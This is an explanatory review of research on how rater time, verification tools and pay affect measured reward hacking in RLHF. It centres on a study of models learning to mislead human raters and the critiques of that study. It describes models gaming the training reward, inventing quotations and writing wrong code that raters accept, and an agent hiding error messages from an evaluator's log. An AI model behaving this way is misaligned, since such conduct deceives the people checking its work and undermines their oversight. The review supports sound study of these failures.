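# How rater time, effort and verification tools change measured reward hacking

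## What does it mean for a rater to miss a reward hack, and how is the miss rate measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, chiefly language models, on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it where people can recognise a good answer but nobody can write down in advance what makes it good. A known weakness is that training rewards a model for whatever its judges approve, and judges sometimes approve work that is wrong. Reward hacking is the general term for raising the training reward without doing the intended task better.

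Raters, the people who judge outputs, miss more or fewer reward hacks depending partly on how many minutes they have per item, whether they can search, open the source documents or run the code, and whether they earn anything for being accurate. Comparing these conditions requires counting misses, and the simplest counts can mislead.

### RLHF and its three rewards

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic RLHF pipeline. Developers start with a language model that can already follow users' questions. They collect people's preferences between outputs and train a separate reward model to predict them. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF is now only one part of post-training, the methods that make a language model useful after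 its initial training on text. Another part rewards models on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF a proxy at best, which is why optimising too hard against it causes problems.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. True correctness is what the developers want. Human judgment is an individual's verdict under ordinary limits, usually including a time limit. The training signal is a cheap automatic stand-in for human judgment, such as a reward model, used because asking a person about every output during training would cost too much. The stand-in inherits the weaknesses of human raters, who take shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and tend to approve answers that sound assertive or are long.

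In Wen and colleagues' programming task, true correctness, human judgment and the training reward could differ widely. A model wrote Python solutions to algorithmic problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as truly correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, on average 34 per problem. Students judged the programs and had ten minutes, in which they could write and run their own tests. Raters in a pilot wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded a program during training if it passed the two easiest benchmark tests. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as raters correlated with one another (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49). A program could therefore earn the full reward, and quite possibly satisfy a student too, while failing most of the benchmark's tests.

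A rater misses a reward hack only when a wrong output earns the training reward and the rater also accepts it. Some reward hacks earn the reward but would not fool a person. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier summarisation model that exploited ROUGE, an automatic score, and wrote barely readable summaries that any reader would reject.

To call an output wrong, researchers need a gold label, the verdict they treat as true. Wen and colleagues say that untimed experts, often several together, typically determine true correctness. In their reading task, which uses a dataset of long passages called QuALITY, three to five people without time limits had settled the right answer to each question, while the raters in the experiment had three minutes. A miss is therefore a disagreement between a limited check and a more thorough one, and it would disappear if the limited check became as thorough. An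 error that the untimed experts also overlook does not count as a miss, and a faulty gold label can make a correct verdict look like a mistake.

### Approval, error and false positive rates

Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct and counted any answer above 50% as acceptance. Three rates follow from that. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that raters accept. The evaluation error rate is the share of all outputs on which the rater and the gold label disagree, in either direction. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept, and this is the miss rate proper. (The formulas printed in the paper for the error and false positive rates use the symbol for the training signal, where the text means human ratings.)

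A simple identity connects approval to the miss rate:

approval rate = (share correct × acceptance of correct outputs) + (share wrong × false positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the law of total probability to derive how a judge's approval rate depends on the model's true accuracy and the judge's error rates. The paper is about AI raters, but the arithmetic is the same for people. In its example, a judge accepts 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones. If half of a model's outputs are correct, the judge approves 60% of all outputs, which overstates the model's accuracy. At a true accuracy of 75%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out. Above that, the approval rate is too low, so a model that is right 90% of the time gets an approval rate of 84%.

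The identity also shows why a rise in approval is ambiguous. Suppose raters accept 80% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and a model is right half the time. Approval is 55%. If the model improves to being right 70% of the time and the raters don't change, approval rises to 65%. Approval also rises to 65% if the model doesn't improve but raters start to accept 50% of its wrong outputs, so gold labels are needed to tell which change occurred.

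Someone who knows both acceptance rates can use the identity to recover the share of correct outputs from the approval rate. However, acceptance rates measured on one model may not hold for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that, on a set of biology questions, one AI judge accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones by 38 percentage points when the answers came from Qwen 2.5, but by only 9 points when they came from Gemma 3. Using the same acceptance rates to correct the results for both models in that test could give a confident estimate with the wrong sign. The problem is especially serious in RLHF research, where the hypothesis under study is that raters judge a model less accurately after training than before, so researchers have to measure the rates separately for each version.

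The evaluation error rate has a related flaw. It combines raters' mistakes on correct and wrong outputs, so it changes with the proportion of outputs that are correct. If raters misjudge 20% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, the error rate will rise when the model becomes less accurate, even if the model is no more convincing.

### Comparing models on the same questions

The false positive rate is calculated only over wrong outputs, which avoids that problem, but it still depends on which questions the model got wrong. Suppose a model answers 50 easy and 50 hard questions, all wrongly, and raters accept 20% of the wrong answers to easy questions and 60% of those to hard ones. The false positive rate is 40%. If training then teaches the model to answer 40 of the easy questions correctly, most of the remaining wrong answers are to hard questions, and the false positive rate rises to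 53%, although no wrong answer has become more persuasive.

Wen and colleagues guard against this by computing the false positive rate only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. They first drew 200 questions, half that both versions got right and half that both got wrong, and then 50 that only one version got right. They reweighted the verdicts to represent an average sample when computing the approval and error rates.

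In misinformation research, an apparent improvement in detection may have come from easier test items. The Bad News game is meant to teach players to recognise manipulative headlines, and an earlier study of 1,002 people in India found that they were better at telling true headlines from false ones after playing. But the second test always used a different set of headlines from the first. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) repeated the exercise with 150 Indian participants, switched the order of the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant improvement. The two studies also recruited their participants differently, which may help explain the different results.

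Comparing a model before and after training only on questions it got wrong both times does not make the errors fully comparable. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, each question has only two options, so two wrong answers always pick the same option and only the supporting argument differs. Wrong programs, however, can differ greatly in how wrong they are. In one pair printed in the paper, the program from before training passed none of the benchmark's tests and the one from after training passed 26.8%. Both count as wrong, but the second is probably harder to fault for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. Questions the model got wrong both times are also likely to be harder than average, so the miss rate on them may not hold for a model's errors in general.

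### Suspicion and discrimination

The false positive rate can fall because raters detect errors better or because they reject more of everything, including good work. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to distinguish the two when people oversee AI systems. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well someone can detect errors, from response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the same evidence.

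In its standard form the theory treats each output as leaving the rater with an impression of correctness that varies along a scale. Correct outputs leave stronger impressions on average than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap, and the rater accepts whatever falls above some threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the two averages, in units of their common standard deviation. Its usual measure is d-prime:

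d-prime = z(acceptance of correct outputs) − z(acceptance of wrong outputs)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(80%) is about 0.84. Raters who accept 80% of correct and 50% of wrong outputs have a d-prime of 0.84 − 0, or about 0.84. Raters who accept 60% of correct and 28% of wrong outputs have a d-prime of 0.253 + 0.583, which is also about 0.84. The second group's false positive rate is 22 points lower, but its raters are no better at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. They have a higher threshold for accepting any output, so they also reject twice as many correct ones (40% instead of 20%).

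| Raters | Accept correct | Accept wrong | d-prime | Errors when 50% of outputs are correct | Errors when 80% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 50% | 0.84 | 35% | 26% |
| More suspicious | 60% | 28% | 0.84 | 34% | 38% |
| Better at detecting errors | 80% | 28% | 1.42 | 24% | 22% |

The effect of suspicion on raters' mistakes depends on the share of outputs that are correct. The suspicious raters make about as many mistakes as before when correct and wrong outputs are equally common, but many more when four outputs in five are correct. Seabrooke and colleagues raise the same concern about news, where general distrust can do net harm because people see more true stories than false ones.

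Any attempt to improve raters risks shifting their threshold without improving their discrimination. Seabrooke and colleagues report that a reanalysis of earlier experiments with the Bad News game found, in all but two cases, that the game made players more sceptical but not more discriminating. AI raters can behave the same way. *Beyond Belief* (2026) tests ways to make language models less susceptible to misinformation, and several of its interventions markedly shifted a small Llama model's threshold but barely changed its discrimination. A few interventions on other models did improve discrimination. Incentives need particular care because, as *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out, changing the payoffs in human experiments shifts the observer's threshold without changing perception.

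The formula for d-prime gives an infinite value if raters accept every correct output or reject every wrong one, so researchers adjust extreme rates before using it. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for example, applies corrected rates when it scores how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. The formula also assumes that raters' impressions of correct and wrong outputs are equally spread out, and if they are not, a change in the raters' threshold alone can alter d-prime. When raters give confidence ratings instead of a yes or no, researchers can trace both acceptance rates across every threshold and measure the area under the curve, as Seabrooke and colleagues do. Both methods need verdicts on correct outputs as well as wrong ones, because a false positive rate alone cannot show whether detection improved.

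### Missed errors and learned misleading

Models make ordinary mistakes and raters overlook some of them, so a false positive rate of 45% for a single model might reflect only difficult questions and hurried raters. A more worrying possibility is that training has made the model's errors harder to spot, by rewarding only the errors that raters, or a reward model imitating them, failed to notice. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure the false positive rate before and after training, with comparable raters and questions.

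Wen and colleagues made that comparison and found a higher false positive rate after RLHF in both of their tasks. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute the training set-up behind this result, though not the general incentive to mislead, in the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* Wen and colleagues also trained a control model directly on true correctness. Its false positive rate rose much less, which points to the flawed training signal rather than reinforcement learning itself as the cause. The control is imperfect on the reading task because the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so the model had no reason to argue well for it. Raters often found its explanations unconvincing and marked themselves unsure.

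Another before-and-after study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that RLHF raised both evaluators' satisfaction and the frequency of misleading language, such as weasel words and unverified claims. This is evidence about what models write, but it doesn't measure the share of wrong outputs that raters accept, which requires a gold label and a rater's verdict for each output.

The model need not intend any of this. When Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour "unintended", they mean that the developers did not aim to produce it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) defines "deceptive inflation" by its effect on the evaluator, who systematically overestimates how well the system has performed. In its example, an agent carries out tasks in a computer terminal while a human evaluator sees only a log of the output. A short addition to a command discards error messages before they reach the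 log. If the evaluator seldom suspects that a clean log hides a failure, RLHF will favour the commands that hide errors, whether or not the agent has any internal representation of the evaluator.

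## What did the best-known human study hold fixed, and does its result stand?

The best-known evidence that RLHF can make a model's errors harder for people to catch comes from an experiment by Wen and colleagues, published at ICLR in 2025. Raters accepted many more wrong outputs from the models after RLHF than before it. But within each task, reading or programming, all raters had the same time cap, tools and pay, so the experiment can't show how miss rates would change under other conditions. Critics have also found serious faults in the training of the reading models. The raters' verdicts on those models are still good measurements, but weak evidence about what ordinary RLHF does. The programming result has held up better.

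### Raters, time caps and pay

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through the freelance marketplace Upwork. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each judged ten practice items, and the researchers then dropped the least accurate, particularly those who agreed with whatever the model argued. For the programming task, they hired 20 people who knew Python, mostly students of computer science or electronic engineering. They dropped those who submitted work that appeared to come from ChatGPT or who wrote careless tests.

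| | Reading | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Raters kept | 35 | 10 |
| Time cap per item | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Means of checking | The passage, shown beside the model's answer and argument | Running the program on the rater's own test cases |
| Pay per item | $3 for a correct verdict, $1.50 otherwise | $1 to $9, depending on the verdict and stated confidence |
| Questions | 250 | 250 |
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Deepseek-Coder, 7 billion parameters |

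This screening probably made the miss rates lower than an ordinary pool of online workers would produce, since it removed the people most inclined to approve everything. Raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and no rater judged the same question twice. The programming interface blocked copying to keep raters from pasting the code into ChatGPT.

Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75% confidence, $2 for "unsure", $2 for a wrong verdict at 75% and $1 for a wrong one at full confidence. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure", and they warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities. The payoffs support that warning because they reward overstating confidence. Someone who thinks a verdict is 60% likely to be right can expect $5.80 from claiming certainty, $3.20 from claiming 75%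 and $2 from "unsure". Both payment schemes still pay more for right verdicts than for wrong ones, which gave raters some reason to check.

The models were small even when the study came out. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the paper describing Deepseek-Coder from 2024.

### How much a reader could check in three minutes

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or about 3,750 words at the usual rate of three-quarters of an English word per token. An adult who reads 238 words a minute, a typical speed for silent reading, would need almost 16 minutes to finish one. In three minutes, they would read about 714 words, or about a fifth of the passage. The true share is smaller, because the rater also had to read the question, both options and the model's argument. Someone reading at 400 words a minute would still cover less than a third.

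Raters therefore had to choose where to look, and the model's argument was probably their main guide. This favours a model that quotes selectively, because raters may spend their three minutes on the lines that seem to support the wrong answer.

Wen and colleagues checked how hard raters worked, and lower effort doesn't explain their extra mistakes on the trained model's outputs. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. Programmers averaged 540 seconds per program before RLHF and 558 after, when they also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones. However, the readers had reached their time limit and the programmers were using at least 90% of theirs, so these figures can't show how much longer the trained model's errors would have taken to find. If a wrong answer took four minutes to check before RLHF and twelve after, readers would have spent three minutes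 on it both times.

### The size of the effect

False positive rates rose in all three set-ups. Two used the reading task, with different reward models. One reward model was specific to the task and was trained to imitate people's verdicts on answers to questions about passages. The other was general and was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write prompts and compare two models' replies.

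| Task and training reward | False positive rate before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in points | Evaluation error rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Wen and colleagues write in their abstract that the rates rose by 24.1% and 18.3%. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases were 59% and 62%.

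Most raters showed the effect, so it did not come from a gullible few. With the task-specific reward model, 71% of readers made more mistakes when judging the trained model than the original, and with the general one 76% did. Nine of the ten programmers also made more mistakes on the trained model. A paired t-test, which measures how easily chance could produce such a difference, gave p-values of 0.003 for both reading set-ups and 0.049 for programming, only just under the customary limit of 0.05.

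The changes in approval and error rates help to show whether raters discriminated less well or merely accepted more of everything. Approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 with the general one and 14.3 for programs, while the models' accuracy hardly moved. Suppose it did not move at all. Then

change in approval = change in correct outputs accepted + change in wrong outputs accepted

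change in error rate = change in wrong outputs accepted − change in correct outputs accepted

with every term a share of all outputs. For programs, approval and error rose by almost the same amount (14.3 and 14.4 points), so the extra approvals all went to wrong programs and raters accepted correct ones as often as before. With the general reward model, wrong answers accounted for 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points. With the task-specific one, raters accepted more wrong answers (up 10.8 points) and fewer correct ones (down 4.8). Their discrimination got worse, which is more troubling than a general drift towards saying yes.

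With the task-specific reward model, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The choice of options may have contributed. Wen and colleagues paired each correct answer with the wrong answer that had attracted the most votes, so hurried readers had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other, or offered evidence unrelated to its answer. After RLHF, it kept to one answer, made subtler logical errors and invented more convincing evidence. On a question about open-access publishing, it supported a wrong answer with a quotation full of economic statistics, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Readers were also fully confident in more wrong answers than before.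 Programmers were more cautious, mostly giving 75% confidence to the wrong programs they newly accepted.

### What the study left out

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of task, asked only whether an output was right or wrong, and did not compare raters of different ability. They describe their time caps as decent but not excessive. They did not vary the caps, raters' pay, or what raters could use to check an output.

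Comparing the two tasks doesn't show how time, pay or tools affect missed errors. Before RLHF, programmers missed errors less often than readers did. They could run code, had more than three times as long and could earn three times as much per item, but they also had different training and judged a different kind of output. Any of these differences might explain the lower rate.

The 24-point rise on reading questions was therefore measured only for a three-minute check. Raters as thorough as the untimed people who settled the right answers would presumably reject nearly all the wrong ones, from either version of the model, and the rise would shrink towards zero. If raters had no time to look at the passage, they would have only the argument to go on, and the rise might be larger or smaller. Wen and colleagues tested one time limit between these extremes, so their data can't show whether ten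 minutes would have removed most of the effect or hardly any.

### Faults in the training for the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had intended to build on the study, but published a critique of it in December 2025. They reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and at first reproduced the training result, with reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of their trained models' answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues released already answered B 88.5% of the time. If A and B are correct equally often, a model that nearly always gives the same letter will be right about half the time, whatever the passage says.

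Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in the code that the training program cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. For about 86 to 88% of the questions, it did not. They also asked GPT-4o to pick the right answer using the full story, and it did so more than 90% of the time, so its judgments are probably accurate enough to support a figure this high.

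The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story, so it could learn which arguments sound right but not whether the story supported them. When a model can't determine the answer and the judge can't check it, the model's only reliable way to earn more reward is to argue better for a guess. The invented quotations are an expected result of such training.

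Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's complaint that the paper never mentions any of this is slightly too strong. Wen and colleagues list their training inputs in an appendix, and the entry for the task-specific reward model contains no passage, so a careful reader could have noticed. But the list also omits the passage from the answering model's inputs and doesn't indicate that the code supplied a shortened one. Few readers would have guessed at the problem, since the paper describes its method as a standard RLHF pipeline.

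### The rerun with the full story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then repaired the set-up and trained again. They gave the full story to both the answering model and the reward model. Because the average passage is longer than Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens, they used Llama 3.1 8B instead. They also rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before answering, whereas the original model answered first and then justified its answer. This time accuracy rose along with the reward and finished above 70%, while the original model had stayed near 50%.

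The post gives two sets of figures for this improvement, 36% to 70% and 49% to 72%, without reconciling them. Guessing between two options scores about 50%, so the 36% probably includes responses with no usable answer. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll mention that early in training the model often ran out of space before finishing, because it now had to reason first. If unfinished responses do explain the lower figure, part of the 34-point rise comes from the model learning to complete its answers, and the 23-point rise better reflects how much its reading improved. In both cases, the model ended well above chance.

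Because they had changed several things at once, they also ran an ablation, a repeat of the experiment with one component removed. They kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts but hid the story from the reward model again and shortened it for the answering model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full text mattered for getting answers right, but reward hacking did not return.

This result counts against part of their argument. Their summary attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, yet the hacking did not return when the text was missing again. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have been enough to prevent it, and they did not test which. They reply that the original finding is fragile in either case, because it depends on an old model or on the details of a prompt. That criticism is fair, but it is different from the claim that the missing text caused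 the hacking.

The ablation is also less decisive than it looks, because Wen and colleagues' critics count reward hacking only when the training reward goes up and accuracy goes down. The hypothesis that Wen and colleagues set out to test requires only that the reward improves a lot and accuracy doesn't. A model whose accuracy stayed at chance while its arguments grew more persuasive would clearly fit that hypothesis, but the critics wouldn't count it as reward hacking.

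The new prompts may have mattered for another reason. They tell the reward model that a separate system marks each quotation as verified if it matches the story word for word and unverified if not, and they instruct it not to trust unverified quotations. The post doesn't make clear whether those marks were still present in the ablation. If they were, the reward model had a verification tool and could detect an invented quotation without seeing the story. The disappearance of hacking would then be stronger evidence about the tool than about Llama 3.1.

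In one of the two new runs, both the judge and the answering model had the story, and in the other neither did. Accuracy rose above 70% with the story and stayed near chance without it. Because a model that can't read the story will answer badly whoever judges it, the runs don't isolate the effect of giving it to the judge.

The rerun covers one of the three set-ups. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, although it had the same blind spot. They had an academic budget, and each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody has measured how often people accept wrong answers from the repaired model.

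### Is a judge without the passage like a hurried one?

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They defend the shortened stories by arguing that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long documents. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose to imitate realistic supervision, since people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer they judge.

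The defence has some support, because three minutes is far too short to read the passage. The human results also support it, because the models learned to persuade a judge that never saw the passage, and the same arguments then persuaded people who had three minutes with it. In this experiment, the two kinds of judge shared enough weaknesses for the misleading arguments to work on both.

A rater with three minutes can still look for a quotation in the passage, or read the paragraphs around a character's name. Some raters did consult the text. One rejected an argument from the untrained model because the lines it quoted did not support its answer. Before RLHF, the raters' error rate was 41 to 43%. Since about half the answers were correct, they must have accepted correct answers roughly 14 to 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The model's arguments can't have helped them much,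 because the model itself was hardly doing better than chance. Most of that modest advantage probably came from the passage.

Even occasional checking can change what training rewards. Suppose a judge accepts 50% of plain arguments and 70% of arguments with an invented quotation that nobody looks up. A judge without the passage can't look quotations up, so it rewards inventing them. If raters look up 40% of quotations and reject every fake they find, they accept 42% of the arguments with invented quotations, and the model does better without them. In this example, looking up about 29% of quotations is enough to remove the advantage. Real raters may check less often than that, but they do check sometimes, and a judge that can never check will reward fabrication whatever their rate is.

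The defence also fits badly with how the task-specific reward model was trained. Wen and colleagues used verdicts from a 2024 study of AI debate by Khan and colleagues, in which the judges had no time limit. According to Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, the first author explained that those judges did not see the whole story either. But they had other help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine and, in some versions, a second AI arguing for the opposite answer. A reward model trained on their verdicts, without access to the tools, simulates neither their judgment nor that of someone in a rush.

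The general reward model resembles a hurried reader of the passage even less, because its training data came from people comparing chatbot replies to their own prompts. Hurried raters also don't justify hiding the passage from the model answering the question. Only the argument from computing costs justifies that, and it applies to developers who train on long documents with short length limits.

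In their reply, Wen and colleagues also call the study a model organism, meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. A reader's comment in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* objects that the paper presented its set-up as natural and that others have cited it as a natural example. The objection seems right, because Wen and colleagues had distinguished their work from earlier studies that induced bad behaviour on purpose. They also tested whether this distinction matters in practice, using a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. A similar probe could identify the flawed code of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their own trained model. That result is a useful warning about the probe, but it doesn't make the training set-up ordinary.

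As a model organism, the reading experiment supports a narrower claim. When neither the model nor its judge can see the evidence, RLHF can teach the model to make arguments that also mislead people who have the evidence and three minutes to use it.

### The programming result

The code for the programming task also cut text short, but did less damage. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the answering model saw at most 384 tokens of each problem, which left roughly a third of the descriptions incomplete (the post gives both 30% and 35%). Its programs were also limited to 384 tokens. They suggest that the output limit may have encouraged dense code, which could explain why raters found the trained model's programs harder to follow. They did not test this guess by retraining the model without the limits, and they write that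 they would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect.

The programming reward came from running each program on two real tests, so it partly reflected correctness, and for most problems the model could see everything it needed. Relying on easy tests is also natural, since the raters mostly wrote simple ones themselves. The 18-point rise needs confirmation mainly because only ten students took part, they judged one small model, and the p-value was close to the significance threshold.

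## Do raters catch more errors when they have more time?

More time helps raters a lot if they have the evidence in front of them and use the time to read it. People who read a whole story before answering questions about it do far better than people who get 45 seconds. Slightly extending a short time limit has made little difference, partly because many people stop before the limit. Half an hour with a web browser does little to help someone who lacks the knowledge a question requires.

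Most of this evidence comes from people who answered questions or chose between arguments written by other people, so it shows only indirectly how often raters accept a model's errors.

### Assigned time and logged time

Researchers can give raters different time limits, or they can log how long each rater takes and check whether slower raters catch more errors. Logging is easier, but it mixes the effect of time with those of item difficulty and rater skill, because raters spend longer on hard items and skilled raters need less time.

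Suppose raters judge 90% of easy items correctly in one minute each and 70% of hard items correctly in four minutes each. If they had spent one minute on each hard item, they would have judged 50% correctly. The extra three minutes raised their accuracy on hard items by 20 points, but in the log, accuracy falls from 90% to 70% as time increases.

Something similar may have happened in *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), which asked 346 people to say whether photographs were real or altered. The altered photographs came from six programs designed to fool image-recognition software, and each participant saw altered photographs from only one of them. When the six groups were pooled, faster participants tended to do better. But two of the groups had much more trouble telling real from altered photographs, and they took about 23 minutes on average, compared with 18 to 19 for the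 other four. Pooling the groups would link slowness with poor performance even if hurrying would not have helped anyone.

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, found the opposite pattern. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces with a chatbot available, and about half of them were warned that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. Then 251 judges compared pieces by warned and unwarned writers and picked the one "written by a human". The fastest quarter of responses favoured the warned writer 48% of the time, close to chance, and slower responses favoured the warned writer 55 to 57% of the time.

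These percentages don't measure accuracy, since both writers had the same chatbot and neither answer was really correct. They also don't show that taking longer helps. The three slower quarters of responses hardly differed from one another, and the judges in the fastest quarter probably weren't trying. The survey made judges wait ten seconds before choosing, and the fastest quarter of responses took less than 10.6 seconds, so those judges apparently clicked almost as soon as they could. At a typical 238 words a minute, they would have read about 42 of the 300 words on the screen.

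Randomly assigning time caps avoids these problems, because hard items and skilled raters are then about equally common under each cap. However, raising a cap can't help a rater who would have stopped before reaching the lower one.

### From 45 seconds to a full reading

The largest difference between hurried and unhurried people comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the dataset Wen and colleagues later used for their reading task. Pang and colleagues wanted questions that nobody could reliably answer by skimming, so they tested each one on readers with and without a time limit. All the readers came from the same pool of 45 crowdworkers, who had passed a reading test.

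The hurried readers could study a question and its four options for as long as they liked. Once they opened the passage, they had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords, then five more seconds to answer. They were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Readers without a time limit read the whole passage first and agreed with the gold label 91.2% of the time.

Besides having more time, the unhurried readers earned a bonus of 50 cents per correct answer instead of 20. Pang and colleagues discarded the work of anyone who scored below 75% in a round, and they had passages redone when a reader disagreed with the question's writer too often. The gold label was the majority vote of these same readers and the writer, so the readers' answers helped determine what counted as correct. To check the labels, Pang and colleagues gave 367 questions to new readers, three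 per question, and the majority of the three was right 93.5% of the time. A majority is usually more accurate than a single reader, so this doesn't exactly confirm the 91.2%. Still, these flaws probably explain only a small part of the 43-point gap.

The full set of questions gives a fairer estimate of what time adds than the hard questions alone, where the gap would look even larger. Pang and colleagues call a question hard if most of its five hurried readers got it wrong, which was true of 49.9% of the questions. At most two of the five can have answered a hard question correctly, so the hurried readers' accuracy on these questions can't exceed 40%. Some questions will have qualified only because several readers guessed wrong, and a second group of hurried readers would do better on them.

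Hard questions don't seem to require much more of the passage than easy ones. Unhurried readers thought at least a third of the passage was necessary for 26.1% of the hard questions and 21.7% of the easy ones. Much of the hurried readers' difficulty was probably finding the relevant lines. Hurried readers improved with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, which Pang and colleagues attribute to better search strategies. The questions are unlikely to have become easier, because the writers earned bonuses for questions that hurried readers got wrong, so practice seems to have added up to 19 points without any extra time.

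QuALITY's unhurried readers took about 50 to 60 minutes for a passage with 20 questions, or 2.5 to 3 minutes per question, including the time to answer three further questions about each one's quality. Wen and colleagues' raters had about as long for each answer, but QuALITY's readers read the passage once and used what they had learned for all 20 questions. If a developer has many outputs to check against the same document, giving them all to one rater could let that rater read the whole document while spending roughly the same time per output as a hurried rater.

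Readers here answered multiple-choice questions, which is a different task from judging a model's answer. They had to choose one of four options, so higher accuracy means they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But these results don't give a false positive rate, because readers never had to accept or reject a wrong answer on its own, and no model was arguing for one.

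### Small increases in a short cap

Adding a minute to a short time limit seems to help raters much less than letting them read the full text. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took questions from a draft of QuALITY and kept two options for each, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. They hired writers to argue for both options and select supporting snippets from the passage, then tested whether the arguments and snippets helped judges choose correctly.

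Parrish and colleagues tried three time limits in a pilot with about 55 crowdworkers. Judges had 60 seconds per question in the first round. In the second, they had 90 seconds for half of the questions, and in the third, they had 90 seconds for half and 120 for the other half. Parrish and colleagues report "virtually no difference" in accuracy between 60 and 120 seconds, and judges were slightly less accurate overall with 120 seconds than with 90. This is only a rough test, because the researchers don't report assigning questions to time limits at random, and judges had more practice by the later rounds.

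One likely reason for the weak effect is that many judges didn't use all their time. In the main experiment, 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds per question, and at least half of their answers left 20 seconds or more unused. The median time was 69 seconds for judges who saw only the passage, 54 for those who also saw the snippets and 57 for those who saw the arguments too.

The pay gave judges a reason to hurry if there was always another question waiting. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents if they were right. A judge who is right 65% of the time earns 41 cents per question on average, which is $24.60 an hour at one minute per question. Taking 90 seconds per question would lower this to $22 an hour, even if every answer were correct.

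Knowing where to look helped judges more than a longer time limit did. Judges with the passage alone were right 63 to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong option, while those with snippets were right 72 to 74% of the time and typically finished 15 seconds sooner. This fits the result in QuALITY, where hurried readers improved as they learned to search.

Judges' accuracy on different kinds of wrong options gives a hint about whether errors that fool hurried people survive a longer look. The researchers chose wrong options that had attracted at least three of QuALITY's five hurried readers or that most readers of the whole passage considered the best distractor. About half of the options met both conditions. With 90 seconds and only the passage, judges were right 70.2% of the time when the wrong option had fooled the hurried readers but was not the full readers'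 choice, and 62.5% of the time when it was the full readers' choice but had not fooled the hurried readers.

Parrish and colleagues expected the opposite because their task closely resembled the hurried one. They suggest that more time and only two options made the hurried readers' mistakes easier to avoid. If they are right, giving raters 90 seconds instead of 45 makes them less likely to fall for errors that fool hurried readers, but not for errors that tempt careful ones. Chance may also have played a part, because three out of five hurried readers can choose the same option by luck. The difference was much smaller when judges had snippets (74.0% against 72.3%).

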